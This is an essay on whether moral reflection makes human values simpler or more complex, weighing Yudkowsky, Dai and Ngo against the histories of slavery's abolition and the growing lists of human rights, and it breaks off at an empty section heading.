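# Does Reflection Simplify or Elaborate Human Values? The Evidence from Moral History

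## What it means for reflection to simplify or elaborate values

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and fairness. They change over time. For example, three centuries ago most states permitted slavery, and now none openly does. Philosophers have long asked what values a person or group would end up with if they could think for long enough, knowing all the relevant facts and the best arguments. These are called idealized values. Artificial intelligence researchers also call them extrapolated values, and care about the question because a very capable machine would need some account of what to aim at.

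People disagree about what idealized values would look like. Some expect reflection to simplify them. People would come to see most of their moral rules as consequences of a few principles, perhaps a single one, and would give up the rest. Others expect human values to stay many and distinct however long people reflect, and some expect the list to grow as people notice concerns they had overlooked.

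Nobody has finished reflecting on their values, so we can't look at the result to see whether reflection makes values simpler or more elaborate. Moral history is the nearest available evidence. Over the past three centuries, people have abolished slavery, written declarations of human rights, claimed a right to privacy, passed laws to protect animals and ecosystems, and in many countries stopped condemning some kinds of sexual conduct. Some of these changes came about through argument.

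Moral change is any shift in what a society considers right, wrong or valuable, whether or not it is an improvement. Moral progress is moral change that someone judges to be an improvement, by a standard they should state. Reflection is revising one's values through argument, evidence and the search for consistency. A planter who frees his slaves because the price of cotton has collapsed has changed his conduct without reflecting in this sense.

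### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the complexity-of-value thesis, which holds that human values do not compress into one rule or a few simple rules. Compression here is understood in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Yudkowsky claims that a full specification of what people care about would remain long even after the best possible compression.

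The usual illustration of complex values is a list by the American philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, just distribution, freedom, adventure and good reputation, and it ends in "etc." According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the basic intuition for the complexity thesis is that the list has more than one item and that few items look easy to define in a way that separates their valuable forms from the rest.

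One objection is that these values reduce to each other, so that people want freedom, for instance, because it makes them happy. Defenders of the thesis respond by considering other ways to produce happiness. A little more freedom does tend to make a person a little happier, but a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find something far more effective, such as keeping a vast number of brains at the highest pleasure they can register. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they don't want freedom merely as a means to happiness.

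*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an evolutionary explanation for why values came out this way. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly and through relatives. In principle an animal could care only about fitness and work out from its knowledge of the world that it ought to eat, mate and look after its sisters, but no animal brain could do that reasoning. Even biologists have understood the causes of reproductive success in detail only within the last century. Brains instead evolved separate rewards for immediate things that tended to accompany reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as the taste of sugar and fat, sex, status, children, alliances and finding things out.

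When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Adding foresight to the existing drives was a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around fitness would have been. The drives therefore persist where they no longer serve reproduction, and people use contraception, eat chocolate and listen to Bach. Selection for the single criterion of fitness had produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Because each drive arose separately and for its own local reason, their origin gives no grounds to expect them to reduce to a common core.

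Defenders of the thesis also offer a counting argument. Most long strings of data have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a billion billion thousand-byte strings can be compressed by even ten bytes. If the specification of human value is a typical string of its length, then any one-line summary of it, such as pleasure or survival, is almost certainly wrong. The argument is only as strong as the assumption that human value is typical in this sense.

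### Values after reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for the designers of a very powerful AI to handle values that they could not write down. He wanted the machine to work out what people would want if they were better placed to judge. He rejected short lists of principles because, he argued, human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a programmer who managed to copy the first ten into a machine would leave out all the others. Such a machine might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

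Yudkowsky's opening example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, thinking that the diamond is inside it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a plain sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. The step from decision to volition can correct for more than a missing fact. Coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we hoped to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It is coherent in that the machine would act only on extrapolated wishes that broadly agree across humanity.

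Yudkowsky named three ways extrapolation could fail to give a clear answer. Spread is unpredictability, where a person might go any of several ways after reflection. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would agree as soon as they heard it, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

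On this account, idealized values could be simple. If some chain of moral reasoning could convince every open-minded listener of a single principle, the extrapolation would arrive at that principle. Yudkowsky thought this possible but quite unlikely.

Philosophers have an older name for the kind of end point he had in mind, reflective equilibrium. In John Rawls's method, as Fanselow (2011) describes it in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, a person works back and forth between her intuitions about cases, the principles that systematize them and her other beliefs, revising them until all her judgments are consistent and she has nothing left to adjust. When a principle clashes with a firm judgment, she may revise either one. She can therefore reach equilibrium with one principle and many abandoned judgments, or with many principles and few abandoned judgments, and we can't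 tell from the definition which is more likely.

Reflection also does not guarantee that the end point is correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has objected to views on which the normative truth is whatever reflection ends in. Such an inquiry seems unconstrained to him, as though it could end in maximizing bricks and thereby make bricks the right thing to maximize. His objection bears on whether anyone should defer to idealized values, and we can ask what those values would be like without settling that question.

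### Dai's challenge

In a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, the computer engineer Wei Dai identified a gap between the evolutionary argument and its conclusion. He granted that people's present motives are complex and that evolution explains why. But if a person's actual values are the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, most of what evolution installed might turn out to be mere behaviour, which she would discard after thinking about it for long enough. The evolutionary account of people's motives therefore doesn't show which of them would survive reflection.

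Some of the complexity in a human brain is plainly not a value. Dai's examples are the tendency of some people with Tourette syndrome to curse at random, and exactly how easily certain people become addicted to gambling. He then considered a harder case, boredom, which Yudkowsky had offered as something people would want to keep. Dai agreed that he gets bored. Asked why he would want a future in which people still do, he traced his reluctance to give it up to a dislike of things that are too easy, and traced that dislike to a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. After that, he no longer saw a reason to keep boredom. In his picture, reflection begins from intuitions, and a person needs a reason to turn any of them into a preference, rather than a reason to delete something from a full set of values.

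In response to the counting argument, he asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare. Large parts of mathematics have short descriptions, and it would take a further argument to show that minds do not.

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* characterizes evolutionary debunking arguments as arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. If such arguments succeed, the history that explains why people have so many values is also a reason to give some of them up.

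Dai's conclusion is limited. He did not claim that human values are simple, only that the argument from evolution fails to show that they are complex, and he used reflective equilibrium as one example of what "actual values" might mean, with doubts about whether it is well defined. He also doubted that everyone would end in the same place. People start with different intuitions, including different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions, and he thought that reflection more often drives them apart than together. Someone who begins with a strong feeling that morality ought to be simple may well finish with simple values, while others do not. (Commenters had several replies, among them that some values, such as love of one's family, defend themselves because the person doing the reflecting still holds them.)

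Dai's own test was introspection about boredom, and one person's introspection is limited evidence. A record of many people revising their values, partly in response to argument, would be better evidence because it would show what they kept, merged and discarded. Moral history is the longest such record. A commenter made a similar suggestion in another LessWrong discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*. The commenter wrote that evolved values need not be consistent, and that people discover conflicts between their values as they grow more reflective and meet new situations. The commenter suggested studying which values have been winning and which losing, and thought most of the forum's readers would be glad to lose one evolved motive, the drive that people get from having an enemy to fear and hate.

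Yudkowsky had also drawn on history. He wanted the extrapolation to run far enough ahead to catch practices that seem normal to us but will one day look as slavery does now. He also imagined Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists would rejoice that slavery had gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. In his terms, the moral conclusions of 2000 lie at a medium distance from people in 1800, because an abolitionist of that time might have come to accept them with enough education and argument.

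The historical evidence does not go much further than this. It shows what people did over a few generations, with partial information, while wars, markets and churches pushed them in various directions. It can show which way values move when argument is among the causes, but not where they would stop.

### How many values become one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described one way reflection could simplify values in *Value systematization* (2023). A person systematizes when they come to see their earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo compares this to the history of science, where physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. Someone systematizing their values has no data in the same sense, and balances simplicity against keeping their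 existing values and goals. Ngo calls this preference for existing values and goals conservatism.

His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as everybody else and end with a principle that covers many of them. But the principle also leads to conclusions that most people find repugnant, so the view attracts mainly people who care about simplicity far more than about conservatism. For example, a man who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie does more good. Milder cases keep more of a person's earlier values, as when concern for the people around them grows into concern for a much wider circle, or when many separate objections to harming nature become an identity as an environmentalist.

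Ngo adds a second step, which he describes for an artificial agent with N values. If the agent merges N−1 of them into one overarching value, the remaining value takes up a disproportionate share of the whole description. Suppose there are eight values, each of which takes ten lines to state, so that each accounts for ten of the eighty lines. Once seven have merged into a single ten-line value, the eighth accounts for ten of twenty lines, and an agent that prefers simplicity has much more to gain by dropping it. Each simplification could thus encourage the next, and the last values to be dropped would be rejected because they did not fit, whatever their merits.

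A reader of Ngo's post doubted that anyone would take even the first step. The reader argued that if you care about X, Y and Z for their own sake and discover a W that generates all three, you have learned a useful shortcut but have no reason to start caring about W instead. Ngo answered that unsystematized values are often too ill-defined to guide a choice, and that systematizing them provides an answer. For example, many people who live by rules will pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but will refuse to push a man in front of it, even though they deny that it matters whether one acts by lever or by hand.

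Another commenter pointed out that people can also resolve a conflict between values by adding a special case, such as "in situations like this, rule X beats rule Y." Doing so makes their moral code longer. Chess players' maxims likewise become finer and gain exceptions as the players improve. Both commenters and Ngo agree that reflection reveals conflicts between values, but they disagree about what people do next.

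Ngo thinks that humans have a stronger urge to systematize morality than any other domain, and notes that hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their taste in food. One of his readers narrowed the claim to modern educated Westerners. This urge is a reason to expect moral history to lean towards simplification, so even a strong tendency towards simpler moral codes would be weak evidence about people's other values.

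### A yardstick

Talk of simpler and more complex moralities needs a measure, or everyone will see what they expected to see. A change simplifies a morality if people afterwards need fewer independent principles and exceptions to state it. It elaborates a morality if they need more independent concerns, or more priorities among those concerns. Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose between a simple model that fits badly and an intricate one that fits well, and one of their solutions, minimum description length, carries over. Write the length of a morality as

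L = L(principles) + L(exceptions and judgments that the principles fail to yield)

and measure both parts in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The second term stops anybody from declaring morality simple by writing down a slogan. If people still hold a judgment that the slogan contradicts, the judgment goes on the bill.

Suppose a society has eight groups and a rule that protects some of them from violence. One can state the rule by giving the number of groups it protects and then identifying them. Giving the number always takes log2(9), about 3.2 bits, because there are nine possibilities, from none to eight. The bits needed to identify the groups depend on how many selections of that size exist. There are 56 ways to choose three groups from eight, so identifying three takes log2(56), about 5.8 bits. There is only one way to choose all eight, so identifying them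 takes no additional bits.

| Groups protected, out of eight | Possible selections | Bits needed to say which |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 56 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 70 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A society that goes from protecting three groups to protecting everyone has therefore shortened its moral rule. The table also shows that a rule protecting nobody is as short as one protecting everybody, so a shorter rule is not evidence of moral improvement. If a society begins with one protected group and adds others one at a time, its rule gets longer until it covers four groups and gets shorter only after that. Whether widening looks like simplification can therefore depend on when the observation ends.

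Exceptions can cancel the saving. Suppose that the society also recognizes ten liberties, and that all eight groups now enjoy all ten, except that one group may not carry weapons. Picking out that exception from the eighty pairs of group and liberty takes log2(80), or about 6.3 bits. That is more than the 5.8 bits saved by moving from three groups to all.

Adding a new kind of concern affects the complexity of values differently from extending existing concerns to new members of the moral community. Suppose people weigh five independent considerations when they judge an action, and then add a sixth, such as privacy. If they can put all six on one scale, they need a definition of privacy and at least one new weight. If they cannot, they need rules about which consideration prevails in a conflict. Privacy can conflict with each of the other five, so they may need up to five new rules. They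 need less new information if the considerations have a fixed ranking, because about 2.6 bits are enough to specify which of the six places privacy takes. They need more if the priority depends on circumstances, because each of the five rules may then have exceptions.

Not every new rule is a new principle. A base principle is one people hold for its own sake, while a derived norm is one they hold because a base principle, applied to the facts, supports it. Laws against selling spoiled milk and unlabelled medicine run to many pages, but they add very little to morality, because anyone who knows some chemistry and knows that people should not poison each other could work out their purpose. Similarly, a list of rights can grow from ten to thirty without any change in the base principles.

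The measure's weakness is that it depends on vocabulary. If the three protected groups in the example happen to be the citizens, and the language has the word "citizen", then "protect citizens" is as short as "protect everyone", and extending protection to everyone no longer shortens the rule. Changing the language provably alters the Kolmogorov complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may exceed the whole difference between two moral codes. Ngo argues similarly that a value is simple for someone if they can state it in concepts they already use to understand the world, and that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. He also notes that pursuing a simple value may require complicated knowledge, so that the mind as a whole gets little simpler, and he leaves that problem open.

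Two precautions reduce this problem. The first is to describe the old and new moralities in the same vocabulary. The second is to count the definition of any new concept, such as an ecosystem, toward the new morality's complexity. Even so, nobody can count the bits in a real society's morality, so the measure can show only the direction of change and sometimes its rough size.

### Four questions for each case

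Applied to a historical case, the yardstick comes down to four questions.

1. Did scope or weight change? Scope is the set of beings or things that count morally, which people often picture as a circle around the self, the image behind the philosopher Peter Singer's phrase "the expanding circle". Weight is how much the interests of a being within the scope count. An old rule that takes in new beings on equal terms tends to shorten a morality. Admitting them at a discount, with a different rate for each, tends to lengthen it.

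2. Did a new kind of consideration appear? A kind of consideration is a type of reason that can bear on a choice, such as suffering, liberty, privacy or the integrity of an ecosystem. A new one counts as elaboration unless it turns out to be an old one under a new name, or a derived norm.

3. Was anything dropped? People may stop judging a matter morally at all, as many have done with usury and blasphemy. They may also lose a value because it no longer fitted the others, which is the pruning that Ngo's account would lead one to expect.

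4. Can one base principle yield the result, and at what cost in rejected judgments? A philosopher can nearly always find a principle that covers most of what a reform achieved. The test is what it fails to cover, and whether the people concerned have given those judgments up. If they have, the morality did become simpler. If they still hold them and only the philosopher has set them aside, the simplicity belongs to the theory.

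## The abolition of slavery and the idea of an expanding moral circle

The abolition of slavery is the best historical evidence that reflection simplifies values. In 1750 British law protected people at home from kidnapping and forced labour but allowed British merchants and planters to inflict both on Africans. Today every state forbids slavery. The change appears to have removed an exception and added nothing, so people can now state the rule about owning human beings in one line.

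The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky saw a similar pattern across European history. In *History of European Morals* (1869), he wrote that benevolent feeling at first includes only the family, and that the circle then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer borrowed Lecky's image and proposed a mechanism for the pattern. In *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), Hanno Sauer calls the expanding circle the dominant account of moral progress, though he regards expansion as only one of many types of progress.

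### Singer's mechanism

Singer starts from animals that help their kin and return favours, as many social animals do. The mechanism begins to work when such animals can talk and challenge each other's conduct. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining the difference. But if a woman takes nuts her neighbours have gathered and forbids them to touch hers, they will ask why the two cases differ. "It benefits me" won't satisfy them, so she has to give a reason that anyone in the group could accept, such as that she is a great warrior and great warriors deserve a bigger share. Even if she picked that reason because it suits her, any equally good warrior can now claim as many nuts, and she will lose her claim when her skill fades. Singer thinks that even this pretence of impartiality allows moral argument to begin.

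So far the neighbours have only ruled out reasons that mention her. Singer goes further, holding that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. One way to do this is to imagine living each of their lives in turn. For example, if someone promises to have dinner with three friends and then their father falls ill, they would imagine the evening from the position of all five people and do whatever satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength.

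Singer then argues that no other basis for ethics survives scrutiny. Suppose someone holds that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If she is expressing a preference, it should count the same as any other equally strong preference. If she is claiming that the rule is true independently of what anyone wants, she must explain what such a truth is and how people could come to know it, and Singer thinks nobody has done so. He applies the same argument to justice and human rights. The argument depends on scepticism about moral truth, but in his preface to the 2011 edition Singer wrote that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics.

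None of this yet protects outsiders. Singer quotes the biblical law that forbids the Hebrews to use an impoverished fellow Israelite as a slave but allows them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations. Israelites could recommend that rule to one another impartially, but not to a Canaanite. Singer argues that people give up the boundary when they notice an inconsistency. They have already accepted that their own interests don't count for more merely because they are theirs. If their only reason for putting their society's interests above another's is that it is their society, they are relying on the kind of reason they have already rejected. People can apply the same reasoning to wider and wider groups. Plato asked the Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks, later reformers extended concern to all humanity, and Singer would extend it to every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

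Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. The people who first counted on notched sticks did not know that counting would lead to square roots, but square roots follow from the use of numbers. He doesn't expect moral progress to be steady. French law, for example, once confiscated the property of foreigners who died in France. The National Assembly ended the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, Napoleon's code revived it for foreigners whose countries did not grant the French equivalent rights, and France dropped that restriction in 1819.

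The central step in this expansion is universalization, which means removing references to particular people or groups from a moral rule so that people treat like cases alike. Universalization shortens the list of exceptions. Singer further claims that a single principle will remain at the end. He argues that if equal consideration is the only rational part of ethics, biological or cultural explanations should discredit everything else, leaving only that principle. He adds that a society would still need ordinary rules, derived from this principle, because people sympathize with individuals far more easily than with mankind.

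The warrior example shows a gap in universalization. Consistency excludes "because I am I" and "because we are we", but it allows "because I am a warrior", which mentions nobody in particular. Defenders of slavery gave reasons of that form, such as that a victor in a just war, who could lawfully have killed his captives, could enslave them instead, or that some people were unfit for freedom. A planter could apply either rule consistently. To refute him, his opponents had to show that his facts were false or that the feature he relied on did not matter morally, and an appeal to consistency does neither.

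### From the Quaker protests to the 1833 act

European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. The historian Alec Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, dates the first unreserved denunciation of slavery to 1688, when a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against it. Their motives were mixed, because they also feared that slave labour would cut their wages. For decades afterwards, opponents of slavery looked like cranks. In the 1730s Benjamin Lay, a vegetarian Quaker, burst into a Quaker meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice.

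Many Quakers owned slaves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his research, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out that the Quakers never developed a fixed theology and so left dissenters more room than other churches did. Reformers among them persuaded the rest that slaveholding was un-Quaker. At first they wanted to keep their own community pure, and they didn't take the cause to the public until around the time of the American Revolution.

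In 1783 an English court heard an insurance claim over the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had drowned 131 captives in the hope of collecting insurance money for them. Campaigners publicized the case, and the first petition against the trade went to Parliament the same year. In 1787 a small group founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Its most energetic member was Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the trade then spread across Britain, local groups sent Parliament large numbers of petitions, and people of different classes and churches stopped buying slave-grown sugar.

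In 1792 the House of Commons voted 230 to 85 to abolish the British slave trade, but the Lords blocked it. The French Revolution and the slave rising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then made a campaign about human equality look dangerous. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

Most campaigners expected slavery to die out once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they asked for a register of slaves to catch smuggling, and then for laws to make slavery milder. The society they formed in 1823 still sought only "mitigation and gradual abolition". Enslaved people were less willing to wait, and in Jamaica in 1831–32 some 60,000 of them joined a strike led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. The authorities responded with vicious reprisals and hanged him. Ryrie thinks that the British public was angrier about attacks on white missionaries than about the killing of slaves.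 In 1833 Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery, which compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved. The act also required freed people to serve an unpaid "apprenticeship", which Parliament later cut short.

### Whether the arguments reduce to one

Several of the campaign's arguments come close to Singer's mechanism. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery produced a medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Christians cited the golden rule, which requires a slave trader to imagine changing places with his captive. Sharpe made a universalizing argument when he told a missionary he had learnt from the Bible that whites had no more right to enslave blacks than blacks had to enslave whites.

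Other arguments against slavery did not depend on widening the moral circle. Brown describes how, in the mid-eighteenth century, people came to see the idea that slaves were captives spared from death in a just war as a convenient fiction. That was an argument about law and fact. Many British Protestants believed that defeat in America was God's punishment for the slave trade. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, warned Liverpool and Bristol to expect the judgement that fell on the biblical slaving cities of Tyre and Sidon. The sugar boycott rested on complicity, and according to one pamphlet, anyone who bought the goods took part in the crime.

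One could try to derive all of these arguments from common humanity, by arguing that the trade was sinful, shameful and criminal because its victims were people. This more or less works for the slave trade, but beyond it the arguments have different implications. A Briton who fears divine punishment of his country has done enough once his country stops, while someone who applies the golden rule has to object to slavery everywhere, and to much of what followed it.

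Belief in the slaves' humanity had not been enough before, either. According to Ryrie, no serious Protestant ever tried to defend the view that Africans were not truly human. Jacobus Capitein, who had been a slave as a child and became a minister of the Dutch Reformed Church, published a defence of slavery in 1742. He cared more about souls than bodies, and he hoped that slaveholders who felt secure in their property would let missionaries preach to their slaves. By Wilberforce's time many Protestants gave much higher priority to freedom in this life, which changed the ranking of their values without reducing the number.

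The campaigners' reasoning doesn't fit Singer's final principle very well either. In a speech reprinted in part by the Atlas Society, Wilberforce told the Commons that once he knew the conditions on the ships he was for abolition, "let the policy be what it might,—let the consequences be what they would". Singer could reply that the captives' interests so far outweighed the merchants' that weighing them would clearly favour abolition. That would explain why Singer's principle supports the conclusion Wilberforce reached, but it doesn't show that Wilberforce held the principle.

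In the United States, Christians argued publicly over whether the Bible permitted slavery. Southern clergy built a careful biblical case for it: Abraham bought slaves, Paul sent a runaway home, and Christ never condemned the institution. Some abolitionists stopped treating Scripture as an authority on slavery. One minister preached in 1860 that "slavery is not to be tried by the Bible, but the Bible by freedom". In the terms of reflective equilibrium, a principle conflicted with a firm judgement, and he revised the principle. Others kept both by adding a special case, saying that the Bible had tolerated slavery only in particular historical circumstances. Ngo and his readers disagreed about whether people revise their principles or add special cases when their values conflict, and American Protestants did both.

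### Why it happened when it did

If argument widens the moral circle, it is odd that the simple arguments against slavery took so long to succeed. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah compares the end of Atlantic slavery with the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China in *The Honor Code*. In a passage quoted on the group blog Crooked Timber (2013), he remarks that people had made the arguments against each practice, in terms we still recognize, well before it ended.

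Appiah thinks honour made the difference. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How to stamp out evil* reports his observation that foot-binding withstood every moral appeal and disappeared only when China's national honour seemed to be at stake. He credits a large part of British abolition to working people, who lived by their own labour and saw slavery as an insult to it. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he called honour "part of the social mechanism" for getting people to do the right thing. On this account, the moral reasoning was complete long before the reform, and honour got people to act on it. That is compatible with simplification, but it means that many people acted out of concern for their own standing, a motive that isn't part of Singer's principle.

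Brown (2006), in *Moral Capital*, also starts from the distance between conviction and action. Antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain by the 1780s, but for a long time hardly anyone acted on it. Brown thinks this gap is normal. He credits the American Revolution with creating the conditions for a movement. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so both sides conceded that slavery was blameworthy. After Britain's defeat, abolition offered Britons a way to recover their moral standing. Brown rejects economic interest as the explanation for abolition, noting that the campaign began when the slave trade was at its height. But he says that all the campaigners except the Quaker Anthony Benezet had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, such as Clarkson's hope of making his name.

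Singer expects some of this. He grants that a person can argue impartially in public and pursue his own interests in private without contradicting himself, and he relies more on public argument over generations than on individual conversions. But his account needs the public argument to start, and Brown thinks it might not have. As 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Brown, summarizes his reasoning, many civilizations had slavery and some people in them questioned it, yet a lasting movement to abolish it arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements.

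In *Making Sense of Moral Change* Brown goes further and claims that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. That is too strong, since Vermont's constitution outlawed slavery in 1777 and the slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves. But Britain did use its diplomats and navy to press other European governments to end their slave trades. The present agreement of nearly two hundred states is therefore much weaker evidence about reflection than it would be if each had reached its conclusion separately.

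The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, doubts that argument alone could have turned people against slavery. She begins with a slaveholder named Brisbane, who found he could not refute the philosopher Francis Wayland's case against slavery but went on justifying slavery for some time. John Newton, the slave trader who became a clergyman, is a similar example. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of another of Anderson's lectures, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously, and only then looked back on it with horror.

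Anderson argues that power biases moral judgement in ways the powerful can't detect by thinking harder. She proposes two correctives. One is contention, in which people disadvantaged by an arrangement press their claims through protest, petitions, strikes or revolt. The other is experiments in living, in which a society tries a new arrangement and learns from the results whether the principles behind it were sound. She thinks such experiments correct biases best when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

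If she is right, a philosopher reflecting alone, however long and consistently, might never reach the conclusions he would have learned through contention with others. Her evidence comes from a handful of post-slavery societies, and it is hard to tell whether former owners learned from a strike or only gave in to it.

### What freedom left open

Abolitionists agreed that nobody should be property but disagreed about what freed people were entitled to. According to Brown, none of them thought that slaves should become fully equal and able to do whatever they wanted. Nearly all expected freed people to go on working. Almost all Europeans believed in racial inferiority, and a person could hold that belief and still oppose slavery.

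Slavery had decided many questions against the slave, and after emancipation each had to be considered separately. One was whether the law may compel a free man to work for his former owner for a few years. Parliament decided in 1833 that it may, then changed its mind. Others were whether planters who own nearly all the good land may set whatever wage they like, whether a labourer who must sign a contract or go hungry signs it freely, whether he may leave before the harvest, and whether he can vote.

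Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour. Anderson argues that freed people, by contesting the terms of their labour, won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for on moral grounds. Freed people also partly corrected white people's beliefs about Black people.

Some of the resulting norms are derived from the base principle of liberty. Anyone who values liberty and knows that a hungry man cannot bargain can work out why a contract might need limits. But people still disagree about the principle itself, and whether it means the absence of legal compulsion or the presence of an acceptable alternative. While most of the people in question were slaves, nobody had to settle this disagreement to say that they were not free.

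### The four questions

Abolition changed the scope of moral concern less than the image of an expanding circle suggests, because most Christian writers already counted Africans as people with souls to save. It did change weight, since the liberty of Africans came to count for more against profit and public order, but it did not make their interests count equally. Partial equality takes longer to describe than either no liberties or full equality. If a society recognizes ten liberties and slaves have none, the moral code doesn't need to list which ones they have. If freed people have four, the code must specify which four, and choosing among the 210 possible selections takes about 7.7 bits. That extra length disappears only when they have all ten. By this measure, emancipation without equality made the moral code longer. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* notes that American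 law kept black citizens in separate schools and at the back of the bus until the 1960s, so an observer who stopped in 1900 would have recorded elaboration.

The campaign against the slave trade introduced no new kind of moral consideration, since kidnapping, cruelty and sin were old charges. A free worker's bargaining position is more plausibly a new consideration, though people who hold a broader view of liberty can treat it as part of liberty.

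Several moral ideas did disappear. People stopped believing that victory in war gives anyone a right to own captives, and that a child can inherit bondage. White Southerners also lost the ideal of a Christian household in which masters and slaves owed each other duties. They lost it through military defeat rather than persuasion, and Ryrie thinks its defenders had the better of the biblical debate. The British Parliament gave more weight to the owners' claims and compensated them. A belief in common humanity could not by itself justify this payment. Perhaps Parliament paid only to secure the votes for abolition, but if members thought the owners deserved the money, then a respect for property survived in the act that abolished this kind of property.

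Singer's principle easily condemns Atlantic slavery, given what the slaves suffered. But it conflicts with a judgement most people hold very firmly, that owning a person would be wrong even if the sum of interests favoured the owner. They haven't given up that judgement, so Singer's theory is simpler than the values they hold. The rule that nobody may own a person fits the judgement, and it is shorter than the rule with exceptions that it replaced. It doesn't settle questions about wages, land and votes, though, and freed people had to argue for each of these separately.

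## Human rights: one idea of dignity and a growing list

In the twentieth century many claims like those of the freed people became entries on official lists of human rights. A human right is a claim that people have because they are human, mainly against their own government. The idea behind the lists is simple, since it gives everyone an equal status, usually called dignity. Yet governments have been lengthening the lists for more than two centuries. If every entry follows from dignity, the underlying morality may have stayed simple while its applications multiplied. If the entries need separate support, human rights are a good example of values becoming more elaborate.

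### How the list grew

In August 1789 the French National Assembly adopted the seventeen articles of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen. It named four natural rights: liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression. Most of the other articles set out what these require, such as freedom of opinion and the presumption of innocence. In 1791 the American states ratified the ten amendments known as the Bill of Rights. Neither document covered everybody. French women did not get the vote until 1944, and the American amendments did not abolish slavery.

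The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. Its thirty articles keep most of the eighteenth-century rights and add social ones, including social security, work, education, rest and an adequate standard of living. In 1966 the Assembly turned the Declaration into two binding treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Lawyers call the three documents the International Bill of Human Rights. The University of Minnesota's *The International Bill of Human Rights* lists them alongside nine core treaties, including the two from 1966.

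The drafters of the covenants changed the Declaration's list of rights. Governments could not agree on what they owed people whose property they seized, and the drafters left out the right to own property. They also left out the right to seek asylum. They added protection for the culture, religion and language of minorities and a right of peoples to self-determination. Both preambles state that these rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", whereas the drafters of 1948 had affirmed dignity without claiming that the rights derive from it.

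Later treaties focused on particular groups: women in 1979, children in 1989, migrant workers in 1990 and disabled people in 2006. On 28 July 2022 the General Assembly voted 161 to none, with eight abstentions, for a non-binding resolution recognizing a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

The list was still growing in 2025. In April the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a treaty on the rights of older people. In July the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognized a right to a healthy climate. Later that month the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion on climate change that a healthy environment is a precondition for enjoying other rights, such as those to life and health.

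### What researchers have counted

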